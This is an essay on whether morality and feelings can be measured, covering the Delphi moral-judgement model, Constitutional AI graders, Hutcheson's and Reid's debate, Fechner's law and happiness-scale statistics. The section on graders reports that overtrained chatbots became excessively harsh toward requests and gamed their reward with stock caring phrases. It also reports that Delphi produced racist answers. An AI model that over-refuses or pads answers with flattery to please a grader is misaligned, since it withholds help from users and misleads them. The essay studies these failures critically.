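Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities built a language model named Delphi that makes moral judgements without definitions of moral terms. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers about everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Given a short description, Delphi returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a phrase. It returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, but rated killing a bear to save a child as okay and killing one to please a child as wrong. The researchers also put Delphi online, where it received more than four million queries.

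In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang and colleagues put Delphi's accuracy on unseen examples at 92.8%. Three crowdworkers assessed each of 1,000 answers, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-3, a general language model, scored 60.2%, and its successor GPT-4 scored 79.5%. But GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so its lower score may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task. When the researchers added context to simple situations, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, but they matched in both direction and amount in only 74.5% of cases.

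This success does not test McDowell's claim, which was about descriptions without moral language. The descriptions Delphi receives contain such language. They mention a car "you stole", or being angry with a librarian "for no good reason", so a person has already made some of the moral judgements. The success can seem to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith because Delphi learned enough of a pattern to judge new cases without a human upbringing or social experience.

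According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending 15 billion as wasteful, and visitors quickly got racist and pro-genocidal answers out of it. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts. The researchers were sure that being in a hurry never excuses running a red light, but found stealing money to feed hungry children harder to judge, because people might excuse it. More data about what people say would not settle whether they should excuse it.

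Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on statements combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every denial as an error. Delphi made errors in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and others of low social standing. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore be accurate descriptions of how the world treats poor people, which Delphi could not distinguish from how it should treat them.

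They trained Delphi further on queries from the public, with corrected answers, which reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that compares Delphi's verdicts on the parts and paraphrases of a situation with ten written rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent overall judgement. The hybrid did 3.7% better on deliberately difficult cases and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones.

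*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi preprint, argues that a model trained this way can at best reproduce the verdicts of the population that supplied its data. For Delphi, these were mainly educated white Americans. Delphi's makers largely agree, and describe it as a predictor of what such people say. For example, it labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. Delphi therefore defines "wrong" as "what these crowdworkers would call wrong", and nobody can write down exactly what that includes.

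### Written principles and a machine that grades by them

Chatbot developers now often combine a written text with a learned judge. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed a language model two answers to the same request and one of sixteen short principles, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They trained a reward model on its choices, then used the reward model to train the chatbot. A rubric is a more detailed text that lists separate criteria, each worth some number of points, and a grader decides which ones an answer meets.

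These texts do not define moral words in Locke's sense. Anthropic explains in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it generally uses words like "good" and "ethical" with their ordinary meaning. It relies on the model to apply that meaning, much as Hart's legislators relied on officials to know what a vehicle is. The scores therefore depend on which model reads the text and with what instructions, as well as on the text itself. If the developer switches to a newer model, what counts as "harmful" may change even if the wording stays the same.

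How much it moves depends on how much graders agree. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), doctors wrote criteria for judging answers to 5,000 health conversations, and the company found that its grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But many medical criteria are concrete, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Zhang and colleagues tested harder cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), using requests that set one value against another. They had several leading models judge whether the answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges agreed only moderately, partly because they read the same rules differently, as Hart would have expected. Even closer agreement would not prove the graders right, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

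Training against a grader creates a further problem, because it steers a chatbot towards whatever answers score highest, including those the grader overrates. When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot too long, it became too harsh about harmful requests, or added stock phrases assuring users that they were valued and cared for. The phrases presumably scored well because kind answers often contain something like them. A grader can therefore apply "kind" reliably to the answers people normally write but wrongly to the answers that training on its scores produces. Delphi could fail in the same way despite its 92.8%, which Jiang and colleagues measured on situations that nobody had chosen for their high scores.

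## Hutcheson's moral arithmetic and Reid's objection

People who agree that two acts are kind may still disagree about which is kinder, and few could say by how much. Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who taught at Glasgow, thought a moral theory had to account for degrees. His contemporary William Wollaston held that an act is wrong when it denies a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* explains that Hutcheson objected because some wrongs are far worse than others, while an act either denies a truth or does not.

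Hutcheson set out his theory in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725; modern edition 2008). The title page of some copies of the first edition included the words "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". Hutcheson believed that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence (the desire for other people's happiness) even when they gain nothing from it. He meant his calculation to show which of several actions is best according to this sense, and how much virtue an action reveals in the person who does it.

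### Comparing actions

Hutcheson says that if two actions bring each person the same happiness, the one that reaches more people has more virtue, and if they reach the same number of people, the one that brings more happiness does. He combines these rules by saying that virtue is in a "compound ratio" of the quantity of good and the number of people who enjoy it, so it is proportional to their product. Suppose a parish can afford either a well that gives 40 families 3 units of happiness each or a school that gives 10 families 8 units each. The well scores 120 and the school 80, so the parish should dig the well.

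Hutcheson concluded from this rule that the best action is the one that "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". Wolfgang Leidhold, the book's modern editor, points out that Leibniz had used a similar formula before him. The formula later became the slogan of the utilitarians.

Hutcheson soon adds more factors to the rule. He allows the "dignity, or moral importance" of a few people to make up for their small number, but does not say how many ordinary people an important one is worth. Harms count against benefits, so a slight good to many may not outweigh an immense evil to a few. An agent must also consider how other people will respond, because an act that is useful in itself may be wrong if others will probably treat it as a precedent for harmful ones. Hutcheson wants the agent to compute the probabilities on both sides. The good a gift does depends on the recipient's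 need as well as the gift's size. If a beggar's need is five times a merchant's, the same coin does the beggar five times as much good, which is why Hutcheson considers gifts from the rich to the poor the most useful and gifts from the poor to the rich mostly foolish.

### Comparing agents

The person who does the most good is not always the most virtuous. We admire a small service more when we learn that it was all the helper could manage, but, as Hutcheson remarks, nobody likes a barren farm any better for hearing that it yields as much as it can. He took this difference as evidence that our approval of people is more than pleasure at what we get from them. If it were only that, we would not care about their abilities.

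To allow for ability, he wrote M for the "moment", or amount, of public good that a person produces, B for the person's benevolence and A for their ability. He wrote I for the private good that people obtain for themselves and S for their self-love. His first two axioms are

M = B × A and I = S × A.

Nobody can observe benevolence directly, but dividing the first equation by ability expresses it in terms of its effects, as B = M/A. But most actions have mixed motives, so Hutcheson treats self-love as a second force that may act with benevolence or against it.

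- If self-love helps, then M = (B + S) × A = BA + I, and so B = (M − I)/A.
- If self-love resists, then M = (B − S) × A = BA − I, and so B = (M + I)/A.

Three hypothetical physicians each have an ability of 100 and do 30 units of good during an epidemic. The first has nothing to gain or lose, so his virtue is 0.30. The second is also working for fees worth 10 units to him, so his virtue is 0.20. The third gives up a comfortable practice worth 10 units and has a virtue of 0.40. The subtraction makes sense only if a physician's fees and the town's health are measured in the same units, and Hutcheson does not say what those units are.

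Hutcheson counted a prospect of gain against the agent only if, without it, the agent would not have acted or would have done less good. Unintended rewards and unforeseen dangers don't change the calculation. He also admitted that the formula measures only outward signs of benevolence, because a person may be benevolent enough to make a great sacrifice and never need to. He thought a kind attempt that fails is as admirable as one that succeeds if the benevolence is equally strong. That fits B = M/A only if M is the good the agent aimed at, but his axiom refers to the good the agent produces.

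The highest possible virtue is 1, which people reach when they do all the good in their power, so that M equals A. Hutcheson thought this was the only basis for the Stoics' boast that an innocent creature could equal the gods in virtue. A god with infinite ability would have to do infinite good to score 1, and could not score more. This maximum, the same for a pauper and a king, makes him an unusual forerunner of the utilitarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that his view may be "scalar", meaning that it deals in degrees of rightness and wrongness instead of drawing a line between right and wrong.

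Hutcheson computed vice in the same way as virtue, with hatred in place of benevolence, so self-interest reduces the guilt of any harmful act it helped to cause. Jonathan Bennett, in the notes to his modernised text of Hutcheson's *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), applies this to a man who murders a woman he hates. By the formula, the murder is less vile if he also stood to inherit her money. Bennett thinks Hutcheson can't have considered such a case and must have copied the rule mechanically from the one for benevolence. That seems likely. Hutcheson says that what he calls hatred is more often self-love combined with carelessness, and if so, subtracting self-love removes most of what he wanted to measure.

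### The algebra goes and the ratios stay

The equations remained in the editions of 1726 and 1729. In the preface to the fourth edition, of 1738, Hutcheson explained that he had left out some mathematical expressions because on second thoughts they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". Some copies of that edition still have them because the printer ran off the sheets before Hutcheson's corrections arrived, and had to replace the affected pages afterwards.

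The correction changed Hutcheson's notation more than his view. In the corrected pages, he still states that the good people do is in a "compound Proportion" of their benevolence and abilities, and that virtue is directly proportional to the good and inversely proportional to the abilities. Anyone who doubts that benevolence can be multiplied or divided has as much reason to object to these sentences as to B = M/A.

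### Reid on what can be measured

Thomas Reid, then a clergyman, made that objection ten years later in *An Essay on Quantity*, which the Royal Society heard in November 1748. According to its subtitle, he wrote it after reading a treatise that applied "Simple and Compound Ratio's" to virtue and merit. He does not name the treatise, but it was almost certainly Hutcheson's.

Reid begins by defining a quantity as what can be measured. It has parts in definite proportions to one another and to the whole, so we can double it, halve it or add to it, as we can with a line. Many people called anything that can be greater or less a quantity. Reid thought this definition too wide, and blamed it for leading writers to use mathematics where it does not belong.

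Pain has degrees but, in Reid's view, fails this test. To talk sensibly about the quantity of a pain, people would need a standard degree of pain that everyone could identify and refer to by the same name. They would also have to compare other pains with it and perceive how much greater or less each one was, "whether by an half, a fifth, or a tenth". If people could do this, Reid argues, languages would have names for amounts of pain as they do for lengths, and patients could tell a doctor how much pain they had as easily as they say when it began. This last argument is weak, since the lack of a name may show only that nobody has yet found a measure. But the two requirements are clear, and Hutcheson does not meet either of them.

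Reid knew that scientists measure many things that have no parts to lay end to end, so he distinguished two kinds of quantity. A proper quantity is measured by its own kind, as a line is measured in feet. He counted extension, duration, number and proportion as the four proper quantities. An improper quantity needs a measure of another kind, and his example is velocity. We can see that one body moves faster than another, but watching them gives us no idea of a ratio between their velocities. We then notice that a faster body covers more ground in the same time, and agree to measure velocity by the distance covered in a given time. Only then can we call one velocity exactly double another. Reid therefore wanted the definition of every improper quantity to include its measure, and he praised Newton for always supplying one.

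He laid down two conditions for giving anything a measure of this sort:

1. It must admit of greater and less.
2. It must be connected with something that has proper quantity, so that the two rise and fall together and each degree of the one has a definite amount of the other corresponding to it.

Hutcheson only appears to follow this procedure. He defines benevolence as good divided by ability, just as velocity is distance divided by time, but nobody had a measure of happiness or ability, whereas we can already measure distance and time. Reid says that until someone assigns exact measures to the affections, computing virtue from them is only "to ring Changes upon Words".

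### The dispute over force

Reid's two conditions do not determine a single measure. For example, the distance covered in a second rises and falls with velocity, but so does the square of that distance. Reid used this to explain a decades-long quarrel among mathematicians about the force of a moving body. Followers of Newton held that the force is proportional to the body's velocity, while followers of Leibniz held that it is proportional to the square of the velocity.

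Newtonians and Leibnizians agreed that a body has more force when it moves faster. Reid argues that this vague notion does not determine what "double the force" means, and that only a definition can. If the Newtonian says "I call that a double force which gives the same body a double velocity", nobody can refute him. Nobody can refute the Leibnizian's definition either, and his conclusions will sound different but mean the same. Reid compares him to a man who calls twenty-four inches a foot and announces that a yard contains a foot and a half. But if either claims to prove his measure by experiment, he must first define a double force, and in doing so he assumes what he set out to prove.

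Leibniz argued that the whole effect of a moving body's force is the height to which it can rise, which is proportional to the square of its velocity. Reid answers that one could as well call the velocity the whole effect. He adds that a body thrown upwards at the equator, where gravity is weaker, rises higher than one thrown at the same speed in Leipzig. By Leibniz's measure, the two bodies would have different forces despite having the same velocity.

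Reid preferred the Newtonian definition because it is simpler and closer to ordinary speech. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article "Quantity" (1842) later gave an example of what he had in mind. A two-pound ball moving at four feet per second will stop an eight-pound ball coming the other way at one foot per second. Most people would say the balls met with equal force, and they would be right if force is weight times velocity, which is 8 for each. On Leibniz's measure, the lighter ball has four times the force of the heavier one.

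Physicists now use both measures, calling them momentum and kinetic energy (with a factor of one half in the second). Reid would have approved, since he recommended separate names for separate measures. But the quarrel had more substance than he thought. Although the *Britannica* sides with him, it reports that the sum of the masses times the squares of the velocities stays the same in a great many interactions between bodies, and that mathematicians solved very hard problems by relying on this. Such regularities in nature may be a good reason to prefer one definition to another, even though a definition cannot be false. Hutcheson had no comparable regularity to justify choosing one way of assigning numbers to ability over the others.

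### Two gifts

Hutcheson's ranking of people by virtue can depend on how the numbers are assigned. Suppose a merchant with an ability of 100 makes a gift that does 20 units of good, and a clerk with an ability of 40 makes one that does 10. By the formula B = M/A, which divides the good done by the person's ability, the merchant's virtue is 0.20 and the clerk's is 0.25, so the clerk is more virtuous.

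If someone else numbers ability by the square roots of the first figures, the merchant has 10 and the clerk about 6.32. Everyone keeps the same place in the order of ability, but the merchant's virtue is now 2.0 and the clerk's 1.58, which reverses their ranking in virtue. The table adds two more ways of numbering ability.

| Numbers for ability | Merchant's virtue | Clerk's virtue | More virtuous |
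|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 40 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 10/40 = 0.25 | Clerk |
| Square roots: 10 and 6.32 | 20/10 = 2.0 | 10/6.32 = 1.58 | Merchant |
| 60 added: 160 and 100 | 20/160 = 0.125 | 10/100 = 0.10 | Merchant |
| Doubled: 200 and 80 | 20/200 = 0.10 | 10/80 = 0.125 | Clerk |

Doubling every ability score halves every virtue score and leaves their order unchanged. Adding 60 to every ability score changes the order, although it preserves the differences between people's abilities. An interval scale, like Celsius temperature, is therefore not enough for Hutcheson's division. He needs a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero, so that it is either true or false that the merchant is two and a half times as able as the clerk. Reid asks for such a scale when he writes of "an half, a fifth, or a tenth".

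Hutcheson could reply that the square roots cannot be the numbers he intended, because they give the merchant a virtue of 2.0, twice what he calls perfect. When he says that virtue is perfect where M equals A, he seems to treat a person's ability as the most good that person could do. Ability is then measured in units of good, so anyone who takes the square root of one must take the square root of the other. If we do that, the merchant scores 0.45 and the clerk 0.50, and the clerk stays ahead.

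The reply moves the difficulty to measuring good. The example now has four amounts of good: the 10 and 20 units that the gifts did, and the 40 and 100 that the givers could have done. If we know only their order, we may equally well number them 10, 30, 40 and 50. The merchant then scores 30/50, or 0.60, and the clerk 10/40, or 0.25. To rule these numbers out, we would have to know how much happier one outcome makes people than another, including outcomes that never happened.

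Some of Hutcheson's comparisons still hold. If the clerk and the merchant do the same amount of good, the clerk is more virtuous whatever positive numbers we use, as long as the merchant has the greater ability. If two people are equally able, the one who does more good is more virtuous. Two of Hutcheson's axioms cover these cases, where one factor is equal, and they require only a ranking of the other factor. The arithmetic fails when one person does more good but also has more ability, and people would have wanted a calculation for those cases.

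### What Reid thought nobody would ever measure

Besides saying that Hutcheson lacked measures, Reid listed things that have degrees but that, he thought, nobody had yet measured or ever could: beauty, wisdom, folly, pleasure and every other affection or appetite, tastes, smells, sensations of heat and cold, and most kinds of probability.

Reid made an exception for games of chance, where we can count equal chances. A die has six, so throwing a five or a six is twice as probable as throwing a six. We can't count chances this way to find how likely a witness is to be lying. Yet in the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed how to put a number on such a belief using bets. We can ask someone at what price they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the witness is lying. If they name 70p, their degree of belief is 0.7.

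This meets both of Reid's conditions, because belief has degrees and the price is a number of pence that rises and falls with it. It also gives a reason to prefer the price to its square or its square root. Suppose the same person, who would pay 70p for the first ticket, would also pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the witness is telling the truth. They would spend £1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly £1, and lose 20p whatever the truth is. To avoid a sure loss, the two prices must add up to £1, as 70p and 30p do. If we square every price, the order stays the same but this rule no longer holds.

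The measure is limited because people who dislike gambling may name low prices for every bet, and Ramsey thought money bets were inexact for reasons like this. Still, it is good evidence that Reid was wrong about probability, though it also supports his view of method, since the measure came from a definition that tied belief to something people could already count.

It is harder to do the same for benevolence. If we measure people's concern for a stranger by how much money they would give up to help, equal gifts may come from very unequal concern, because a shilling means more to a poor giver than to a rich one, as Hutcheson's own rule about need implies. There is also no obvious counterpart to the sure loss. Someone who would give 5 shillings to help one stranger, 5 to help another and only 7 to help both may be inconsistent or may just be running short of money, and nothing forces the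 third amount to equal the sum of the first two.

Reid's own theory gave him little reason to say "ever". A few pages before the list, he remarks that it is not easy to say how many kinds of improper quantity people may in time bring into mathematics. The *Britannica* article acknowledges a large debt to him and repeats his test for pain almost word for word, but it does not go as far as his conclusion. It says of pleasure, pain, beauty and wisdom, "We do not say that they are incapable of measure", only that nobody has measured them yet. It also criticizes Hutcheson's propositions less harshly, accepting them as true as far as they have any meaning. It objects that they tell us no more than ordinary words would, so talk of ratios only makes them look scientific.

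The article suggests how pain might come to be measured. Pain is not made up of smaller pains that we could examine separately, but it may be naturally linked to something measurable. If so, people might one day read off degrees of pain as they read degrees of warmth from the expansion of the fluid in a thermometer. This suggestion is more cautious than Reid's prediction and fits his theory better. Nineteenth-century psychologists looked for such links between sensations and physical stimuli. In the twentieth century, measurement theorists found that a rich enough ordering of combinations of things can sometimes determine their sizes, even when the things have no parts to add up.

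But the thermometer also shows that such a link would not by itself tell us how large the differences are. If we mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divide the space between into a hundred equal parts, their readings differ slightly in the middle. Both read higher for warmer things, but equal steps on one do not exactly match equal steps on the other, and physicists needed a theory of heat to determine which steps are equal. Suppose doctors discovered a substance in the blood that always increased when a toothache got worse. They could use it to rank toothaches, but not to tell whether twice as much of the substance meant twice as much pain.

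## Attempts to find a unit of feeling

Reid had complained that nobody has a standard degree of pain to compare other pains with. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, needed such a standard because he wanted legislators to weigh the pain a punishment causes against the pain it prevents. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he lists four things that determine a pleasure's value to the person who has it: its intensity, its duration, its certainty and its propinquity, or how soon it will come. He adds fecundity and purity, which concern the further pleasures and pains it is likely to bring, and extent, the number of people it reaches.

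People can measure duration and propinquity with a clock, and extent by counting the people affected. Certainty is a probability, which they can calculate at least for dice. Intensity has no such measure. A toothache that lasts two hours is twelve times as long as a burn that lasts ten minutes. If the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by its duration, the burn is worse only if it is more than twelve times as intense, and people can't measure that with a clock.

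In an unpublished manuscript, Bentham proposed giving the number 1 to the faintest pleasure that anyone can distinguish and higher numbers to stronger ones, but this does not explain how to tell a 2 from a 3. He later conceded in print that nobody can measure the intensity of pleasure. He also doubted that one person's happiness could be added to another's, and compared this to adding twenty apples to twenty pears, which leaves twenty of each. He still kept such addition as a postulate, because he thought political reasoning could not proceed without it.

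### Fechner's law and Edgeworth's unit

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth extended Bentham's idea of the faintest pleasure by taking as his unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. He counted all such increases as equal, so a pleasure of intensity 30 would lie thirty perceivable steps above no pleasure. He asked readers to imagine a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that continually registers how intense a person's pleasure is. As he describes it, the needle flickers with the passions and sometimes stays near zero for hours. The total pleasure of a day would be the area under the curve the instrument traced.

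The idea came from Gustav Fechner, a German physicist who had used it in 1860 to measure sensations such as heaviness and brightness. Fechner started from the physiologist Ernst Weber's finding that the smallest change in a weight that people can reliably notice is roughly a constant fraction of the weight they are already holding. This smallest change is now called a just noticeable difference.

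1. By Weber's law, the noticeable change in a stimulus of strength I is kI, where k is a constant.
2. Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation, which can serve as the unit.
3. Each step multiplies the stimulus by 1 + k. So n steps above the faintest noticeable stimulus, I₀, its strength is I = I₀(1 + k)ⁿ.
4. Solving for n gives n = log(I/I₀) / log(1 + k), so the sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus.

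Suppose k is one tenth, which is larger than the true figure for weights but easier to work with. Someone holding 100 grams first notices a change at 110, then at 121, then at about 133. Going from 100 to 200 grams takes about 7.3 steps. Going from 200 to 400 also takes about 7.3 steps, although it adds twice as many grams. Fechner would therefore say that the two changes add equally to the feeling of heaviness.

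According to *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth modelled individuals as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions that included their capacity for pleasure. He also meant his unit to be used for comparing different people, which raises further difficulties. He called the equality of the steps a first principle that nobody can prove, and likened it to the rule in probability that cases we cannot tell apart count as equally likely.

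Edgeworth did not expect anyone to count units of pleasure. "We cannot count the golden sands of life", he wrote, but we can often see that there is more pleasure in one place than in another. In the opening pages of *Mathematical Psychics*, he defends mathematical reasoning without numerical data, and for some problems he is right. A cook who wants to find the best amount of salt for a soup only has to know whether one more pinch would improve it. But to decide whether a better soup today is worth a worse one tomorrow, the cook has to measure, at least roughly, how much better and how much worse they would be.

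### Are the steps equal?

Weber had found which weights people can tell apart. Fechner's second step goes beyond this, and in 1882 the physiologist Johannes von Kries argued that no experiment could establish it. If we put two pounds on someone's skin and then three, and later put ten pounds on the same place and then fifteen, the person feels both increases. But the increases belong to different parts of the series, and the second is a different experience from the first. Von Kries thought that calling them equal means nothing until someone defines "equal" for this case. We can define it as Fechner did, but the increases are then equal only by stipulation.

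Two changes that are equally hard to notice need not be equally large, though Fechner's defenders could reply that they must be. A trained wine taster can distinguish many more steps between a poor wine and a good one than she could before her training. By Edgeworth's count, the difference in pleasure between the two wines is now much larger. Perhaps it is, but she may only have become better at telling apart pleasures that she already had.

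The American psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose types of scale came up earlier, collected evidence against Fechner's assumption by asking people to judge loudness directly. His listeners typically judged a tone to be twice as loud when its level rose by ten decibels, a tenfold increase in physical intensity. If sensation is the logarithm of the stimulus, loudness increases as much from 40 to 50 decibels as from 50 to 60. On Stevens's scale, tones at these three levels have loudness 1, 2 and 4, so the second increase is twice the first. Both scales put the tones in the same order. Stevens's method also assumes that a sensation the listener calls "twice as loud" is twice as great, and von Kries could have objected to that too.

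Bertrand Russell made a similar point about intensities in general in an 1897 article on number and quantity. We can measure an intensity only through some other magnitude that varies with it, and treating equal amounts of that magnitude as equal amounts of the intensity is a convention. Such a convention need not be arbitrary if a theory supports it, as with temperature. But Fechner had no comparable theory of sensation, and when Stevens measured loudness by a different method, he got a different result.

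### The Ferguson committee

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists, under the physicist Allan Ferguson, to report on whether anyone can measure sensations. The committee's main test case was a loudness scale that Stevens and Hallowell Davis had published.

The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the committee, held that all measurement rests on physical addition. To give numbers to weights, for example, we find two stones that balance each other and call each 1. We then put both in one pan and call a third stone that balances them 2. This works because combining stones follows the rules of arithmetic. The order makes no difference, and adding a stone always makes the pan heavier. Other quantities can be measured only because laws connect them with quantities we can already add, as density is connected with mass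 and volume. Campbell saw no way to put one sensation on top of another. Playing two tones together combines the sounds, but someone still has to judge how loud the result seems.

The committee issued its final report in 1940, still divided. One of the physicists, J. Guild, wrote that a law relating the size of a sensation to its stimulus was meaningless, rather than merely false, until somebody could say what it means to add sensations.

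Stevens replied in 1946 that Campbell had mistaken one kind of measurement for all measurement. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, which determines whether the result is an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. He was right that Campbell's demand is too strict as a general condition. Pouring one bucket of water at 20 degrees into another at the same temperature does not produce water at 40 degrees, yet Celsius is a good interval scale.

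But classifying scales does not show which kind a scale of loudness or pain is. Calling it an interval scale means claiming that its steps are equal, which von Kries had questioned. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Discourse on measurement* (2025) that scientists cannot directly verify that an index is the true measure of anything, and have to build a case from theory and experiment, as they did with the thermometer. The statistician Frederic Lord famously answered Stevens's restrictions on averaging with "the numbers don't know where they came from". Researchers can indeed average ordinal numbers, but that doesn't show that the average measures anything about people's feelings.

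### Happiness from 0 to 10

The Happier Lives Institute's *the comparability of subjective scales* describes how, for much of the twentieth century, most economists used "utility" to refer to preferences and largely gave up on measuring feelings, until interest returned in the 1970s. Governments now ask large numbers of people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and average the answers.

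*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) states the difficulty in the usual way. A person with happiness H gives the answer R = r(H), where the reporting function r is unknown except that it rises with H. Fabian et al. (2024) describe the critics' worry that, although an answer of 7 indicates more satisfaction than a 6, we can't tell from the answers whether going from 3 to 4 is as large a change as going from 5 to 6.

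This can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. Now suppose the steps near the top are larger, so that an answer of 8 stands for a feeling of 10, while answers of 3 and 6 still stand for feelings of 3 and 6. With the same answers, the second town now has the higher average, 6.5 against 6.

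Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that almost every comparison of average happiness is open to this. Surveys often offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", so researchers usually assume that happiness follows a bell-shaped normal distribution and estimate each group's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the share of people who give each answer. Bond and Lang then relabel each level of happiness x as e^(cx), with c above 0. This keeps everyone in the same order, but it stretches the top of the scale. The group's average becomes

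exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

so a wider spread raises it. Take a group with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.2. With c = 1, the first group's new average is about 4.48 and the second's is 4.57, which reverses their order. A mirror-image relabelling stretches the bottom and lowers the average of the group with the wider spread. Unless the two spreads are exactly equal, one of the two relabellings will reverse the ranking for some value of c.

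In the appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018), Bond and Lang try this on nine prominent findings. They used the World Values Survey of 2010–2014 to compare countries, and European surveys from fourteen countries to compare the harm of unemployment with that of inflation. The table shows some of their results. In the first and last rows, they make happiness about as unequally distributed as wealth is in the United States.

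| Assumed distribution of happiness | Nigeria's rank among 59 countries | Sweden's rank | Harm of one point of unemployment, relative to one point of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail of very happy people | 1st | 24th | None: unemployment appears to raise happiness |
| Normal | 5th | 12th | 1.73 |
| Long tail of very unhappy people | 59th | 5th | 2.07 |

A much milder stretch at the top of the scale is enough to make unemployment and inflation appear equally harmful. Other findings are harder to overturn. Average happiness in the United States has not risen with national income, and Bond and Lang could get a clear positive relation only by assuming that happiness is more skewed than American incomes.

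Nobody has shown that feelings are distributed like wealth, and a close resemblance seems unlikely. But the normal distribution is no better supported, because researchers chose it mainly for convenience. Bond and Lang also note that stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect on the sums as giving more weight to the least happy. One official may think that the step from 2 to 3 is a larger gain in happiness than the step from 7 to 8. Another may think that the two gains are equal but that the first matters more because it goes to someone worse off. Both could use the same numbers, and the survey would not show which of them was right.

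### Predicting what people do next

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) checks how satisfied people said they were with their home, partner, job or health against whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital within the next year. The data come from yearly surveys that follow the same people, covering 1984 to 2018 in Germany, 1996 to 2020 in the United Kingdom and 2001 to 2020 in Australia, with a total of about 700,000 observations.

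In nine of the twelve combinations of country and action, a single satisfaction score predicted the action better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. The margins were mostly small. The score explained 9.1% of the variation in moving house in Germany, compared with 8.9% for the facts, and 4.4% of the variation in changing jobs in Britain, compared with 2.0%. These figures include the effects of age, survey year and fixed differences between individuals, which were part of both models. Kaiser and Oswald concede that nine out of twelve is not decisive.

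They also found that the probability of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as scores rose. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*, people who rated their jobs 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. The lines bend a little and fit best at the upper scores, where most people's answers lie. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for feelings that have no units.

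After this, it is hard to deny that people's answers carry real information, but equal steps between answers may not reflect equal steps in feeling. Suppose that workers who score their jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4 quit with probabilities of 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Perhaps their feelings are also spaced at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each unit of satisfaction lowers the probability by five points. Or perhaps their feelings are spaced at 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the probability falls by five points for each unit of the square root of satisfaction. The survey results would be identical in both cases because they show only how answers relate to quitting. A curve in how feelings relate to answers can cancel out a curve in how feelings relate to quitting.

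Kaiser and Oswald could say that such a cancellation would be a strange coincidence, since they found similar lines for four kinds of action in three countries. This has some force, but it would be less of a coincidence if people decided whether to leave by consulting the same rough impression of their lives that they use to choose a number in a survey. Their answers and decisions would then match each other well, however either related to how much better one life feels than another.

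Pedersen and colleagues reject the conclusion. They point out that the number of Beach Boys records people have bought would also predict arthritis and heart disease, because it is related to age, but nobody would call it a measure of health. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kaiser and Oswald asked people directly about what they wanted to measure. In a better example of theirs, the weights and heights of several stacks of identical blocks lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, although weight and height are different things. So a straight line between answers and actions does not show that either of them measures feeling.

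Their criticism goes too far when they object to a published claim that people in poorer countries gained three times as much happiness from a cash gift as people in richer ones. They think the claim presupposes a ratio scale, but comparing gains requires only an interval scale that both groups share. However, they also say there is no evidence that different measures of happiness agree even to that extent, and if they are right, the claim is still doubtful.

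### How uneven the scale would have to be

*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that researchers should ask how close the answers come to having equal steps, because "ordinal or cardinal?" is too narrow a question. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) have developed this idea furthest, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. They score the unevenness of a scale from 0, when all its steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range. On a scale with three answers, which has two steps, a score of 0.2 means that one step covers 60% of the range and the other 40%. For any published result, they can calculate how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse it.

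Some results hold however the steps on the scale are spaced. Kaiser and Vendrik (2023) found a condition for this that amounts to checking every cut-off. If married people are more likely than unmarried people to answer above 1, above 2, and so on all the way up, no spacing can give unmarried people a higher average happiness. The two towns fail this check because more people in the first town answer above 5, but more people in the second town answer above 7.

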